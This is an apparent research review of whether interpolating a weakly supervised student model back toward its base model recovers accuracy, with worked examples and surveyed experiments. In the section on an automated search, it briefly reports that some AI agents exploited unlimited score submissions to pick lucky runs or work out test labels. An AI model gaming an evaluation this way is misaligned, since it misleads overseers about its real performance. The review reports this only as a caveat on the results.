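A lower squared error doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 80% of a set of questions. The student gives "yes" a probability of 99% on all of them, and an uninformative base model gives it 50%. At α = 0.6, averaging the probabilities gives about 79%. The average squared error is 0.25 for the base model, 0.196 for the student and 0.160 for the mixture. The mixture has a lower error than both ends because it corrects the student's overconfidence, but it gives the same answers as the student and so is no more accurate.

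Accuracy can fall even as squared error improves. In this example with invented numbers, the correct score on both items is +1, and any positive score counts as correct.

| Model | Score on item A | Score on item B | Total squared error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.3 | +0.2 | 2.33 | B |
| Equal mixture | −0.1 | +1.1 | 1.22 | B |
| Student | +0.1 | +2.0 | 1.81 | A and B |

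The mixture gains by moving the student's score on item B back toward +1, although the student's answer was already correct. On item A, the mixture changes a narrowly correct answer to a wrong one.

Accuracy can also peak partway along the path while squared error falls all the way to the student, if a few questions have very large errors that shrink steadily. The theorems below concern squared error or the position of the weights, so they predict accuracy only indirectly.

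### Random noise in the labels

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove a result about the interpolation path for linear models with more weights than training examples. The model is pretrained on one task, then fine-tuned on n examples of a related task whose labels contain independent random noise. Fine-tuning either fits these labels exactly while moving the weights as little as possible, or includes a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pretrained weights.

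Under further assumptions about the data and the two tasks, the fine-tuned model has a lower error on the new task than the pretrained one, and mixtures close enough to the fine-tuned end have a lower error still. The guarantee holds with high probability as long as the penalty is weaker than

$$\lambda' = \frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{n\,\zeta_2},$$

where σ̃² is the variance of the label noise and ζ2 is the variance, per weight, of the part of the new task that is specific to it.

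Consider one direction in weight space that fine-tuning learns completely. Let b be the squared error from what the base model lacks along that direction, and v the squared error from noise that the student absorbed. The mixture's error is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 b + \alpha^2 v.$$

Mixing at α = 0.9 removes 19% of the noise error and brings back only 1% of the base model's error. If the base model's error is b = 1 and the noise error is v = 0.5, the total falls from 0.5 to 0.415. This is the zero-overlap case, because random noise in the new labels is unrelated to the base model's errors.

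The limit on λ suggests that interpolation helps here by compensating for too weak a penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, explain why a threshold of this form appears in ordinary linear regression. When the true weights and the noise follow normal distributions, a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the product of n and the variance per weight gives the lowest average error any method can achieve, so a mixture couldn't improve on it. Hao and colleagues describe averaging as more effective than regularisation, but their proof for the new task alone covers only students with a penalty below λ′.

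They also tested averaging on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset of instructions and replies, once with each of two kinds of penalty. GPT-4 graded the models' replies to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. Averaging the fine-tuned models with their base models raised all six scores, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. The table omits the base models' scores, so it doesn't show that the mixtures beat both ends.

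The theorem doesn't directly apply to weak labels, because a supervisor's mistakes aren't independent noise. Random errors matter less as the number of examples grows, but a supervisor that favours long answers teaches the same bias however many answers it labels. The overlap formula still applies to such mistakes, but their overlap with the base model's errors is no longer guaranteed to be low.

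Part of a supervisor's error does come from random noise, though. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study a supervisor that learned from n noisy true labels and a student that learned from N weak labels. Both use fixed features that can represent the task almost perfectly. If the supervisor uses d_w feature dimensions, the student uses d_s, and they share k, then their errors from this noise are proportional to

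$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{d_w}{n}, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{k}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w-k}{n}.$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the dimensions they share but averages out most of the other noise. Their example is recognising the brand of a car. If the supervisor relies on the car's design and the student relies on the logo, the supervisor's errors look random relative to the logo, so they tend to cancel over many examples.

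For instance, let n = 1,000, N = 5,000, d_w = 100, d_s = 50 and k = 20. The supervisor's noise error is proportional to 0.100 and the student's to 0.0208, of which 0.020 comes from the shared features. If the base model never saw the supervisor's training labels, this inherited noise should on average have no overlap with the base model's errors. That favours recovery, but even without interpolation, the student's noise error is already about four fifths lower than the supervisor's.

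### The mistakes a student rejects

The main theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes precise how much a student gains by failing to fit its supervisor. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under the theorem's assumptions,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

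The theorem assumes that the student is the closest function to the supervisor within a convex set of functions, and that this set contains the true answer. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, as the set of all linear functions of frozen features does. Under these assumptions, the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem. A second theorem allows the true answer to lie slightly outside the set and the student to learn from a finite sample, but adds some error terms to the inequality.

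These results compare the student with its supervisor, not with the base model. We can add the base model in the simplest case, where the student can learn any linear function of frozen features and the base model is also such a function. The part of the supervisor's error that the student doesn't reproduce then has zero overlap with the base model's error, so the base model's error overlaps equally with the student's error and the supervisor's.

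Suppose this overlap is 0.15, the base model's error is 0.50 and the supervisor's is 0.30. With a misfit of 0.10, the student's error is 0.20, which is larger than the overlap, so some mixture beats both ends. With a misfit of 0.20, the student's error is 0.10, which is smaller than the overlap, so no mixture does.

The inequality doesn't apply to the mixtures, because they don't minimise the distance to the supervisor, so their extra misfit isn't evidence of a gain.

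### Fast and slow lessons

Early stopping can separate a skill from a mistake if the student learns them at different speeds, while interpolation scales both equally. A penalty on distance from the base weights can also separate them, but less than early stopping does. In the linear model used earlier to compare checkpoints with mixtures, the student learns along each direction at a speed equal to the curvature s, which is how sharply the training loss bends in that direction.

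Ali and colleagues derive the share of the full change that early stopping and a distance penalty keep along each direction. Their model starts from zero, but the same shares apply to changes from any starting point. The table compares three models that each keep 86% of the change along a direction with s = 1.

| Method | Share kept | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α = 0.86 | α | 86% | 86% |
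| Early stopping, t = 2 | 1 − exp(−st) | 86% | 18% |
| Distance penalty, λ = 0.157 | s/(s + λ) | 86% | 39% |

Early stopping and the penalty both hold back the slow direction, although early stopping does so more sharply. No choice of λ makes the two methods identical in every direction, but Ali and colleagues prove that with λ = 1/t, the expected squared error in the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the penalised weights.

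Which method works best depends on where the supervisor's mistakes lie. Suppose the base model lacks one skill, which gives it a squared error of 1. The student has fully learned the skill, but it has also copied a mistake with a squared error of 0.5. The skill lies along one of the two directions above and the mistake along the other. Choosing the best α, t and λ gives these errors:

| Where the mistake lies | Best mixture | Best stopping time | Best penalty |
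|---|---|---|---|
| Slow direction | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Fast direction | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Interpolation removes a third of the error whether the mistake is slow or quick to learn. Early stopping removes almost all of the error when the mistake is slow to learn, but it can't beat the fully trained student when the mistake is quick to learn, and the penalty barely does.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a model in which early stopping works extremely well. The supervisor and the student each have one hidden layer of random, fixed units, and only the output weights are trained. The supervisor has a limited number of units, while the student has infinitely many and starts from zero. The student learns simple patterns faster than complicated ones, so stopping at the right time lets it learn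 a simple task while avoiding many of the supervisor's more complicated errors.

If we scale the problem so that predicting zero everywhere gives a squared error of 1, the stopped student's error can be about the square of the supervisor's, up to a constant factor. A supervisor's error of 0.1 could become roughly 0.01. Their formulas also show that no stopping time can do better than the square. (For ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, these results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones.)

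If training never stops, the student reproduces its supervisor exactly, errors included, and no mixture of this student with its starting point beats the student itself. Let r be the truth minus the supervisor's prediction. The supervisor is the best fit its units allow, so r is uncorrelated with its predictions. The overlap between the starting model's error and the student's error is then |r|², which is also the student's squared error, so α* = 1. In the same model, early stopping can cut the error from 0.1 to around 0.01.

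A blank starting point has no knowledge to contribute, however. If the student instead starts from a base model with predictions f0 and again ends up reproducing its supervisor, the overlap becomes

$$\langle e_0,e_1\rangle = |r|^2 - \langle f_0, r\rangle.$$

Moving back from the student toward the base model now helps exactly when ⟨f0, r⟩ is positive, meaning that the base model's predictions correlate positively with the part of the truth the supervisor missed. This is probably the clearest theoretical version of the recovery hypothesis, though it applies only to linear models and to a supervisor that is as good as its features allow.

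If the supervisor has overfitted its training data, however, even a blank starting point can help. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They prove that the student cannot beat the supervisor if the supervisor's penalty was at or above its best value. If the supervisor's penalty was too weak and the student has more examples than input dimensions, a student with a suitable penalty beats the supervisor.

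Their inputs vary equally in every direction, so with abundant data the student's penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor. This is equivalent to interpolating between zero and the supervisor. In this special case, their result describes an interpolation path, and a mixture helps by correcting the supervisor's overfitting.

### What pretraining adds

A real base model already has knowledge, and the student may lose some of it. Moniri and Hassani also study a task with one part that is easy to learn and one that is hard, such as holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The easy part is vocabulary and grammar, which are specific to the language. The hard part is logical reasoning, which is useful in many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part, and the student has already learned the hard part in pretraining.

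They prove that one gradient step on the supervisor's labels aligns some of the student's weights with the easy part while keeping their alignment with the hard part. They also remark, without proof, that too much training on these labels can make the student forget the hard part.

If the student did forget, interpolation could recover some of the lost skill. In a linear example, the base lacks only the easy part, the student lacks only the hard part, and each has a squared error of 1. An equal mixture has half of each skill and an error of 0.5, so it beats both ends. But a student that stopped after learning the easy part would have both skills in full, so the theory supports early stopping more than interpolation.

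Weak labels may also cause less forgetting than true labels. In the mathematical model of *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ordinary fine-tuning destroys pretrained features that correlate with the feature the task requires, but training on weak labels doesn't. If the student hasn't forgotten anything useful, interpolating toward the base model restores less.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on the quality of the base model in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their theory, the correct answer depends on a single direction in the input data, and pretraining finds the direction along which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, fine-tuning on weak labels stays in a region where the true signal can outweigh the supervisor's bias. Their upper bound on the student's expected error falls during training,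 then levels off at a value that is higher when the supervisor is more biased or the training steps are larger.

In a simulation of 2,000 steps, students with good starting points quickly beat their supervisor, then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's error. The theorem doesn't predict this decline. *From Linear to Nonlinear* also reports an observed decline from overtraining on plentiful data, which its proof doesn't cover. Such a decline makes it more plausible that moving the weights partway back toward their starting values would help, but neither paper evaluates mixtures of the starting and final weights.

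Yao and colleagues also tested whether pretraining matters, using 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. They trained students from these checkpoints to judge which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful, using labels from models with about a billion parameters. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and their accuracy then levelled off. They trained only a new output layer on a frozen network, so the untrained end of each interpolation path gave no meaningful answers.

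The geometry of the theory suggests when averaging could help. Suppose limited pretraining data leave the base model's direction 40° from the correct one, and the supervisor's bias leaves the student's direction 40° away as well. The average of the two models is only about 31° from the correct direction if their errors point in unrelated directions, but still 40° away if their errors point in the same direction.

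## What happened when weights were averaged after training on wrong labels?

Nobody seems to have published a trace of the interpolation path itself, so the nearest evidence comes from studies that averaged, restrained or corrected weights in related settings where some training labels were wrong. The kind of mistake matters for interpreting their results, because averaging two models should reduce the errors they don't share but leave the ones they do.

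Burns and colleagues showed how much the kind of mistake matters by training simple classifiers on a frozen network's features to judge answers to science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could learn to reproduce its mistakes and ended up little better than the supervisor. The researchers then trained a student on true labels, randomly flipped to match the supervisor's error rate, and it became much more accurate than those labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate, and the student roughly recovered that supervisor's original accuracy.

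Ordinary training therefore averaged out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones. If a method removes only random mistakes, more training examples might have the same effect.

### Five ways of holding the student back

Burns and colleagues also tried several standard ways to stop a language model from fitting its weak labels too closely. The labels came from real weak models, so the mistakes were systematic. The researchers kept a moving average of the weights during training, increased weight decay (which shrinks the weights), used dropout (which switches off random units during training), trained only low-rank adapters, and trained a linear output layer before fine-tuning the rest. None of these methods clearly improved the results.

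The moving average sounds most like interpolation, but it produces different models. After each training step t, it updates

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

where β is slightly below 1. If the average starts at the base model, the base model's share after T steps is β^T. With β = 0.999, that share is about 61% after 500 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from weights along the route that training took, which needn't follow the straight line to the student.

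In the earlier linear example, the student learns a skill at rate 5 and a mistake at rate 1. If training stops at t = 2, a plain average of all the weights since the start keeps 90% of the full change for the skill and 57% for the mistake. A mixture of the base model and the student that keeps 90% of the skill also keeps 78% of the mistake. Like early stopping, a running average can hold back what the student learns slowly.

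The null result is still mildly discouraging, because a running average was the only alternative that matched interpolation in the work on CLIP, and here it gave no improvement. But Burns and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, didn't fully tune the methods, and expect that more thorough attempts could do much better.

They also note that their students were bad at imitating weak labels, so restraining the weights could matter more when a student can fit those labels well, as they expect of future models supervised by people. When they added random noise to the weak labels in another test, the students reproduced the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but didn't become more accurate. Lower agreement with a supervisor helps only if the student still learns enough from the supervisor's correct labels.

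Weight decay is also a poor substitute for moving toward the base model, because it usually pulls weights toward zero. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) compared weight decay with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, using correctly labelled photographs of dog breeds. Plain fine-tuning of a pretrained image model scored 82.9%, weight decay scored 83.0%, and the distance penalty scored 89.0%. This case favours the distance penalty because the pretraining photographs included many dog breeds. Neither method helped on photographs of car models.

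### Limiting the distance from the base model

Li and Zhang then tested a distance limit with wrong labels. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. In most runs, they changed some training labels at random. In another, they used a second network's predictions as labels, about 25% of which were wrong. Only this case resembles weak supervision. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

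| Wrong training labels | Plain fine-tuning | With a distance limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 65.02 | 69.45 | 4.43 |
| 40%, random | 57.49 | 62.74 | 5.25 |
| 60%, random | 44.60 | 51.24 | 6.64 |
| 80%, random | 27.09 | 30.15 | 3.06 |
| 25%, another network's mistakes | 67.49 | 68.86 | 1.37 |

The limit helped about three times as much with 20% random errors as with 25% systematic errors from the second network. The plain version already used early stopping, so the limit added a benefit beyond that. The systematic errors did less harm than the random ones despite being slightly more common, perhaps because the second network mostly confused similar rooms. Part of the difference may therefore be that the limit had less damage to undo.

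The method is closely related to interpolation. After each training step, the algorithm checks whether the weights W have moved more than a distance D from the base weights W0. If they have, it moves them straight back to the limit:

$$W \leftarrow W_0 + \frac{D}{\lVert W-W_0\rVert}\,(W-W_0).$$

This is interpolation toward the base model with α = D/‖W − W0‖, except that training continues afterwards. Later updates can therefore use the limited distance for the changes that reduce the training loss most, which isn't possible when interpolating once at the end. The gain of 1.37 points is some reason to expect a benefit from staying near the base model, but it isn't enough to predict how an interpolated model would score.

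Li and Zhang found that the last layers moved furthest during fine-tuning, so their full method lets later layers move further than early ones. It also replaces some labels with the network's own confident predictions and gives less weight to examples that the network fits badly. Together, these changes gained 7 to 13 points over plain fine-tuning when the label errors were random, but only 2.6 points when the errors were the second network's mistakes, which follow a pattern the student can learn.

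### Averaging several students

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of reward models trained to judge which of two summaries was better. They treated labels from a larger language model as the truth. In one experiment, they swapped 25% of the training labels, trained two reward models on the same data in different orders, and measured accuracy along the straight line between the two models' weights, separately for each kind of example.

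The reward models had memorised many of the swapped labels. They gave the swapped answer on slightly under half of those training examples. They were about 77% accurate on new examples of the same kind, so without memorisation we would expect them to give the swapped answer only about 23% of the time.

Averaging the weights reduced this memorisation more than averaging the outputs did. The weight average was slightly worse on correctly labelled training examples, similar or better on new ones, and better on summaries written by other models. But all the scores on other models' summaries were within about a percentage point of each other, so forgetting the swapped labels improved accuracy on new questions much less than one might expect from the drop in memorisation.

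Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with the simplified network from the earlier work on spurious features. Suppose each training run learns a feature with probability p. If we average the outputs of many runs, the feature's influence is proportional to p. If we average their weights, it is proportional to p², because averaging weakens both the part of the network that selects the feature and the part that uses it. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence either way. If a fifth of the runs learn a feature, its influence drops to 0.2 of the full value with output averaging and 0.04 with weight averaging.

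This suits random wrong labels, which each run may memorise in its own way, but not a systematic mistake that every run learns.

On the path from a base model to its student, the question becomes whether the base model already uses a feature. Assume that any feature both models use has the same strength in each. The simplified network then gives these influences at α = 0.7:

| Who uses the feature? | Output mixing | Weight mixing |
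|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student only | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Base model only | 0.30 | 0.09 |

If the base model already uses the features needed for the task, and fine-tuning adds a bad habit, averaging the weights weakens the habit and leaves the model's skill at the task intact, which would count as recovery. But if fine-tuning also had to teach the skill, averaging weakens both by the same factor.

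Ramé and colleagues also averaged two checkpoints from a single run on ordinary labels, which worked less well than averaging separate runs. They suggest that early checkpoints are too inaccurate and late ones too similar to each other. This may also help explain the null result for moving averages. The base model is an extreme case of an early checkpoint: it differs a lot from the student, which could make averaging useful, but it is also much less accurate on many tasks.

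### Correcting a speech recogniser's mistakes

In *WARM*, any systematic mistakes in the labels would come from the larger model that supplied them, which the experiment treats as correct. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used true transcripts to study systematic mistakes directly. The experiments used Whisper, a family of speech-recognition models, and recordings of English in ten African accents. Whisper produced the training transcripts itself, and its mistakes often depended on the speaker's accent.

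The researchers corrected these mistakes using weight differences:

1. Take five accents for which true transcripts are available. Fine-tune one copy of Whisper on the true transcripts and another on machine transcripts of the same recordings.
2. Subtract the weights of the second copy from those of the first. Call the result τ.
3. Fine-tune a third copy on machine transcripts of the other five accents. This is the student.
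4. Add λτ to the student, where λ is a positive number chosen on the accents with true transcripts.

They repeated the procedure with the two groups of accents swapped. The table gives the average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken. The rate can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors. In each column, the pretrained model and the model that produced the transcripts are the same.

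| Model | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 106.5 | 54.9 |
| Student | 89.3 | 47.2 |
| Moving average of the student's weights | 98.7 | 55.6 |
| Corrected student | 57.7 | 45.0 |
| Model trained on true transcripts | 62.6 | 41.0 |

The first two rows are the endpoints of an interpolation path from the pretrained model to a student trained on systematic mistakes, but the study reports no results for points between them. The moving average was clearly worse than the student at both model sizes, and for Whisper Small it was about as bad as the pretrained model. One possible explanation is that the average still contained a lot of the pretrained weights.

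The correction worked very well for Whisper Tiny and modestly for Whisper Small. To see how it relates to interpolation, let Δ be the weight change that fine-tuning makes to the pretrained weights θ0. The corrected model has weights

$$\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{machine}}^{\text{new accents}} - \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{machine}}^{\text{old accents}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{true}}^{\text{old accents}}.$$

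If machine transcripts change the weights in nearly the same way for both groups of accents, this is approximately

$$\theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{machine}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

At λ = 0.3, the method in *Pseudo2Real* subtracts 30% of the weight change the student got from training on machine transcripts and adds 30% of the change another copy got from training on true transcripts. Interpolating toward the base model at α = 0.7 would do only the subtraction. The paper's comparison doesn't include the student at α = 0.7, which would show how much of the gain comes from the subtraction.

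It also leaves out a simple average of the student and the copy trained on true transcripts of the old accents. For Whisper Tiny, that copy scored 88.2 on the new accents, about the same as the student's 89.3. A simple average of two such models might have done better than either, without isolating the machine's mistakes.

Lin and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 0.5 for five pairings of a student with a model that produced its transcripts. Error fell until λ reached about 0.2 or 0.3, then rose sharply. The curve doesn't run between a base model and its student, so its low point isn't evidence that performance peaks partway between them.

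Whisper Tiny's gain may also overstate how many copied mistakes the correction removed. On Ijaw-accented speech, the word error rate fell from 157.7 to 61.3. Wrong and missing words can contribute at most 100 points to the rate, so at least 57.7 points of the student's rate before correction came from extra words that nobody had said. Much of the improvement could come from inserting fewer extra words. Lin and colleagues found such a difference on Twi-accented speech, where the corrected student inserted 262 extra words and the model trained on true transcripts inserted 670. The two models made other kinds of errors about equally often.

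One sentence from their test set does look like a recovery. A speaker said that a child who "survives" should have checks for the "later appearance" of a disease. The pretrained model got "survives" right but transcribed "later appearance" as "data appearance". The student got "later" right but turned "survives" into "is a vice", much like a mistake in its training transcripts. The corrected model got both right. As in the earlier two-item example, each of the first two models was right where the other was wrong, so a mixture of the two might also have gotten both right. But Lin and colleagues picked the sentence as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are.

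The correction depends on the same mistakes recurring in both groups of accents. For Whisper Small, it raised the error rate on Hausa-accented speech from 58.2 to 78.0. When Whisper Large supplied the transcripts for Whisper Small, the correction produced no average gain. In that setup, averaging eight corrections, each from a different cluster of speakers, lowered the error rate from about 45.3 to 41.9. None of these students learned from a model smaller than itself, so the transcripts were weak labels only in that their errors were systematic.

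### Merging adapters trained on weak preferences

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on preferences between answers from models that were all less capable than it. They took pairs of models from the same family, had both answer the same questions, and marked the larger model's answer as the better one. Then they trained a separate low-rank adapter on the preferences from each pair and merged the adapters.

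The table gives average scores for reasoning questions and for questions that require searching documents. The reasoning merge combines three adapters and the search merge combines four.

| Model | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single adapter | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Plain average of the adapters | 76.5 | 56.9 |
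| Average after aligning the adapters | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Plain averaging beat the best single adapter by 3.2 points on search but was 0.7 points worse on reasoning. The preference labels were also less reliable for reasoning. Among pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, the larger model's answer was correct about 66% of the time for reasoning and 84% to 89% for search. These pairs were less than a quarter of the data, because usually both answers were right or both were wrong. With only two tasks, it could be a coincidence that averaging did worse where the labels were less reliable.

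These mistakes are partly systematic, since a student can learn to favour the larger model's style even when that model's answer is wrong. Different model families can have different habits, though, and averaging weakens any habit that only one adapter learned. In a plain average of four adapters, a change found in only one of them falls to a quarter of its size, while a change common to all four keeps its full size. Interpolation toward the starting model would shrink both equally, so it may not reproduce all of the gain on search.

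Sun and colleagues also measured how merging affects behaviour. One adapter produced a model that adapted its searches 88.9% of the time but checked its information only 5.3% of the time. Another produced a model that did so 14.7% and 75.9% of the time, respectively. After alignment and merging, the figures were 56.7% and 61.2%. On each behaviour, the merged model scored above the midpoint of the two adapters but below the better one, so neither behaviour alone meets the test for an interior peak. Yet the merged model averaged 54.8 over all the search questions, compared with 53.7 and 52.9 for the separate adapters. Finding an answer can take both good searching and careful checking, so a model that compromises on each can still produce more correct answers.

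Another control helps separate the effect of the weight change's size, which is all that α controls, from the effect of its direction. On one search benchmark, an average of the adapters' components scored 36.9, while the aligned version scored 38.2. Rescaling each matrix in the average to match its size in the aligned version raised the score to 37.2. Most of the difference therefore came from the direction of the change, which interpolation toward the starting model cannot alter.

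### What an automated search found instead

In the study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents raised PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents were free to try weight averaging, but none of the five agent methods the researchers describe uses it. Those methods scored between 0.62 and 0.93. The 0.93 method averages the outputs of 16 separately trained models, after discarding the most extreme ones. The agents may have tried weight averaging elsewhere and dropped it, so its absence from five examples is weak evidence against it.

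The scores also need some caution because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky training runs or work out test labels. This is a more extreme version of choosing the best mixing weight on the test set.

The method with a PGR of 0.78 addresses the same problem as interpolation, because it combines the base model's predictions with the supervisor's labels, but it does so separately for each question. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on questions of that kind, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the base model's prediction of which of two replies is better. The student then trains on the resulting probabilities.

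For example, suppose the base model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such questions, whichever reply is better, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 1.7,$$

or a probability of about 63%, so the base model prevails. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the probability of A falls to about 17%, and the supervisor prevails. A single mixing weight can't make this distinction.

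Wen and colleagues tried the same method on Claude Sonnet 4, where its best gain, 0.5 points, was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's answers, because its preferences were too weak to correct many labels when they asked it to choose between A and B. They suspect that a better way of asking would help, since they tried only a one-token answer and never let the model reason first. Such weak preferences would be a serious problem for interpolation if they reflect what the base model knows, because moving the weights toward the base model would weaken the supervisor's mistakes without adding much knowledge to correct them.

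## Why might the result differ by task?

The knowledge a mixture needs to correct the supervisor's mistakes usually has to come from the base model, which contains far more of it for some tasks than for others. The mistakes also differ between tasks, and some are easier for a student to learn. Researchers have measured the base model, the fine-tuned model, or both on several tasks, but none of the mixtures, so the curves between the two models are predictions.

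### Yes/no language tasks

In the prompting tests by Burns and colleagues, the largest base models did much better than smaller ones, so accuracy at α = 0 depends heavily on model size, even on the same task.

With a small base model, moving the weights from the student back toward the base model probably improves accuracy little. If the base model barely prefers either answer, its scores are all close to zero, and the mixture's score is roughly α times the student's. The mixture would therefore give the same answers as the student, with the same accuracy, until α was close to 0. If the base model is strongly biased toward answering "yes", accuracy would probably start to fall at a larger α.

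A large base model can contribute more knowledge, but it also makes a better student. On language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. For these large models, prompting with five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. The prompted base model and the student can therefore be close in accuracy, which makes an interior peak easiest to get, as long as the two models make different mistakes.

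The open models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after it. Linear interpolation between those scores gives 81.0% at α = 0.8, so a mixture there would have to score more than 1.5 points above that to beat the student. By the earlier estimate from the same experiment, removing all the extra copied mistakes would gain only 1.5 to 2.9 points. A large recovery therefore looks unlikely on an average task of this kind.

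### Chess

The base models' pretraining data included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle in the same format as these games, as a list of the moves so far, and the model had to continue with the best move. Pretraining was therefore practice for the puzzles, but the players in those games didn't always choose the best move, so the base models still had something to learn from the puzzles.

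Each student trained for five passes over 50,000 puzzles labelled by its supervisor. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was close to the student in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR was also lower for larger students. The base models improved with size, so some students of much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning.

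In those cases, moving the weights from the student back toward the base model should raise accuracy, but a mixture counts as recovery only if it also beats the base model. If the supervisor taught the student only bad moves, accuracy would probably keep rising until α = 0, the base model. Accuracy would peak between the two models only if the student had also learned something useful, such as looking for a winning move instead of a natural one.

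The best mixing weight may also depend on how hard the puzzle is. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with correct labels, using several difficulty cut-offs between 800 and 1300. The fine-tuned models did better than the originals on the full test set, but about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. Wrong labels can't explain the lack of improvement on hard puzzles, since every label was correct.

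A weak supervisor probably gets mostly easy puzzles right, so the useful training signal would come mostly from those, and its labels for hard puzzles would often be wrong. The best α is therefore probably lower for hard puzzles than for easy ones. A single curve for all puzzles could hide this, so it would be better to plot accuracy separately for each range of ratings.

Training a better student may be more useful than interpolating a bad one back toward the base model. Burns and colleagues also had the supervisor label puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. With two models in between, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off.

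### Chatbot preferences

On chatbot preferences, students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even with supervisors close to their own size. That leaves a lot of accuracy to regain, which might seem to make this task a good candidate for interpolation.

The base model has no ready way to express a preference, because its untrained scores for replies have no particular meaning. Accuracy therefore probably starts near 50% and climbs toward the student's as the weights move from the base model to the student. Moving back toward the base model would weaken the mistakes learned from the supervisor, but also the student's ability to turn a reply into a useful score. Keeping the student's output layer and mixing only the other weights might avoid part of this loss. An experimenter could also ask the base model in words which reply is better, though Wen and colleagues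 got only weak preferences from Claude Sonnet 4 when they tried this with one-token answers.

Burns and colleagues first trained the base model to predict the replies in the comparison data, both good and bad, without using any preference labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. When they also used true labels to choose the best stopping point, PGR reached about 30–40%. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so this extra training may also have given the student information that a real developer wouldn't have.

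With this extra stage, the path can start from either the original base model or the prepared model, saved just before training on preferences. The prepared model is probably the better choice, because interpolating toward it would undo only the changes from the weak labels, while interpolating toward the base model would also undo some of the useful preparation.

### Answering questions

A student can beat its supervisor and still be worse than the model it started from. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong ceiling 90%, PGR is 0.33 whether the strong model scored 50% or 75% before training on the weak labels. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if this training improves the strong model.

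In one study, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned on answers from small open models. Both were already chat models, so the α = 0 end would include the effects of earlier fine-tuning. On math problems from GSM8K and MATH, none of three weak supervisors improved GPT-3.5-Turbo, and training on their labels often made it substantially worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo could already do this kind of problem, so it probably learned little from the supervisors except their mistakes. If its original and fine-tuned weights were interpolated, accuracy would probably be highest at or near α = 0.

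Another task was to answer questions in the voice of a pirate. The supervisors usually got the voice right but made factual errors. Falcon 7B, for example, named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in a film that starred Paul Newman. This task separates the voice, which the student should learn, from the knowledge it should keep. After training on the weak answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored much lower on content, and worse supervisors lowered the score more. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original model listed several, while the version trained on Falcon's answers replied in a pirate voice that it would give some but didn't list any.

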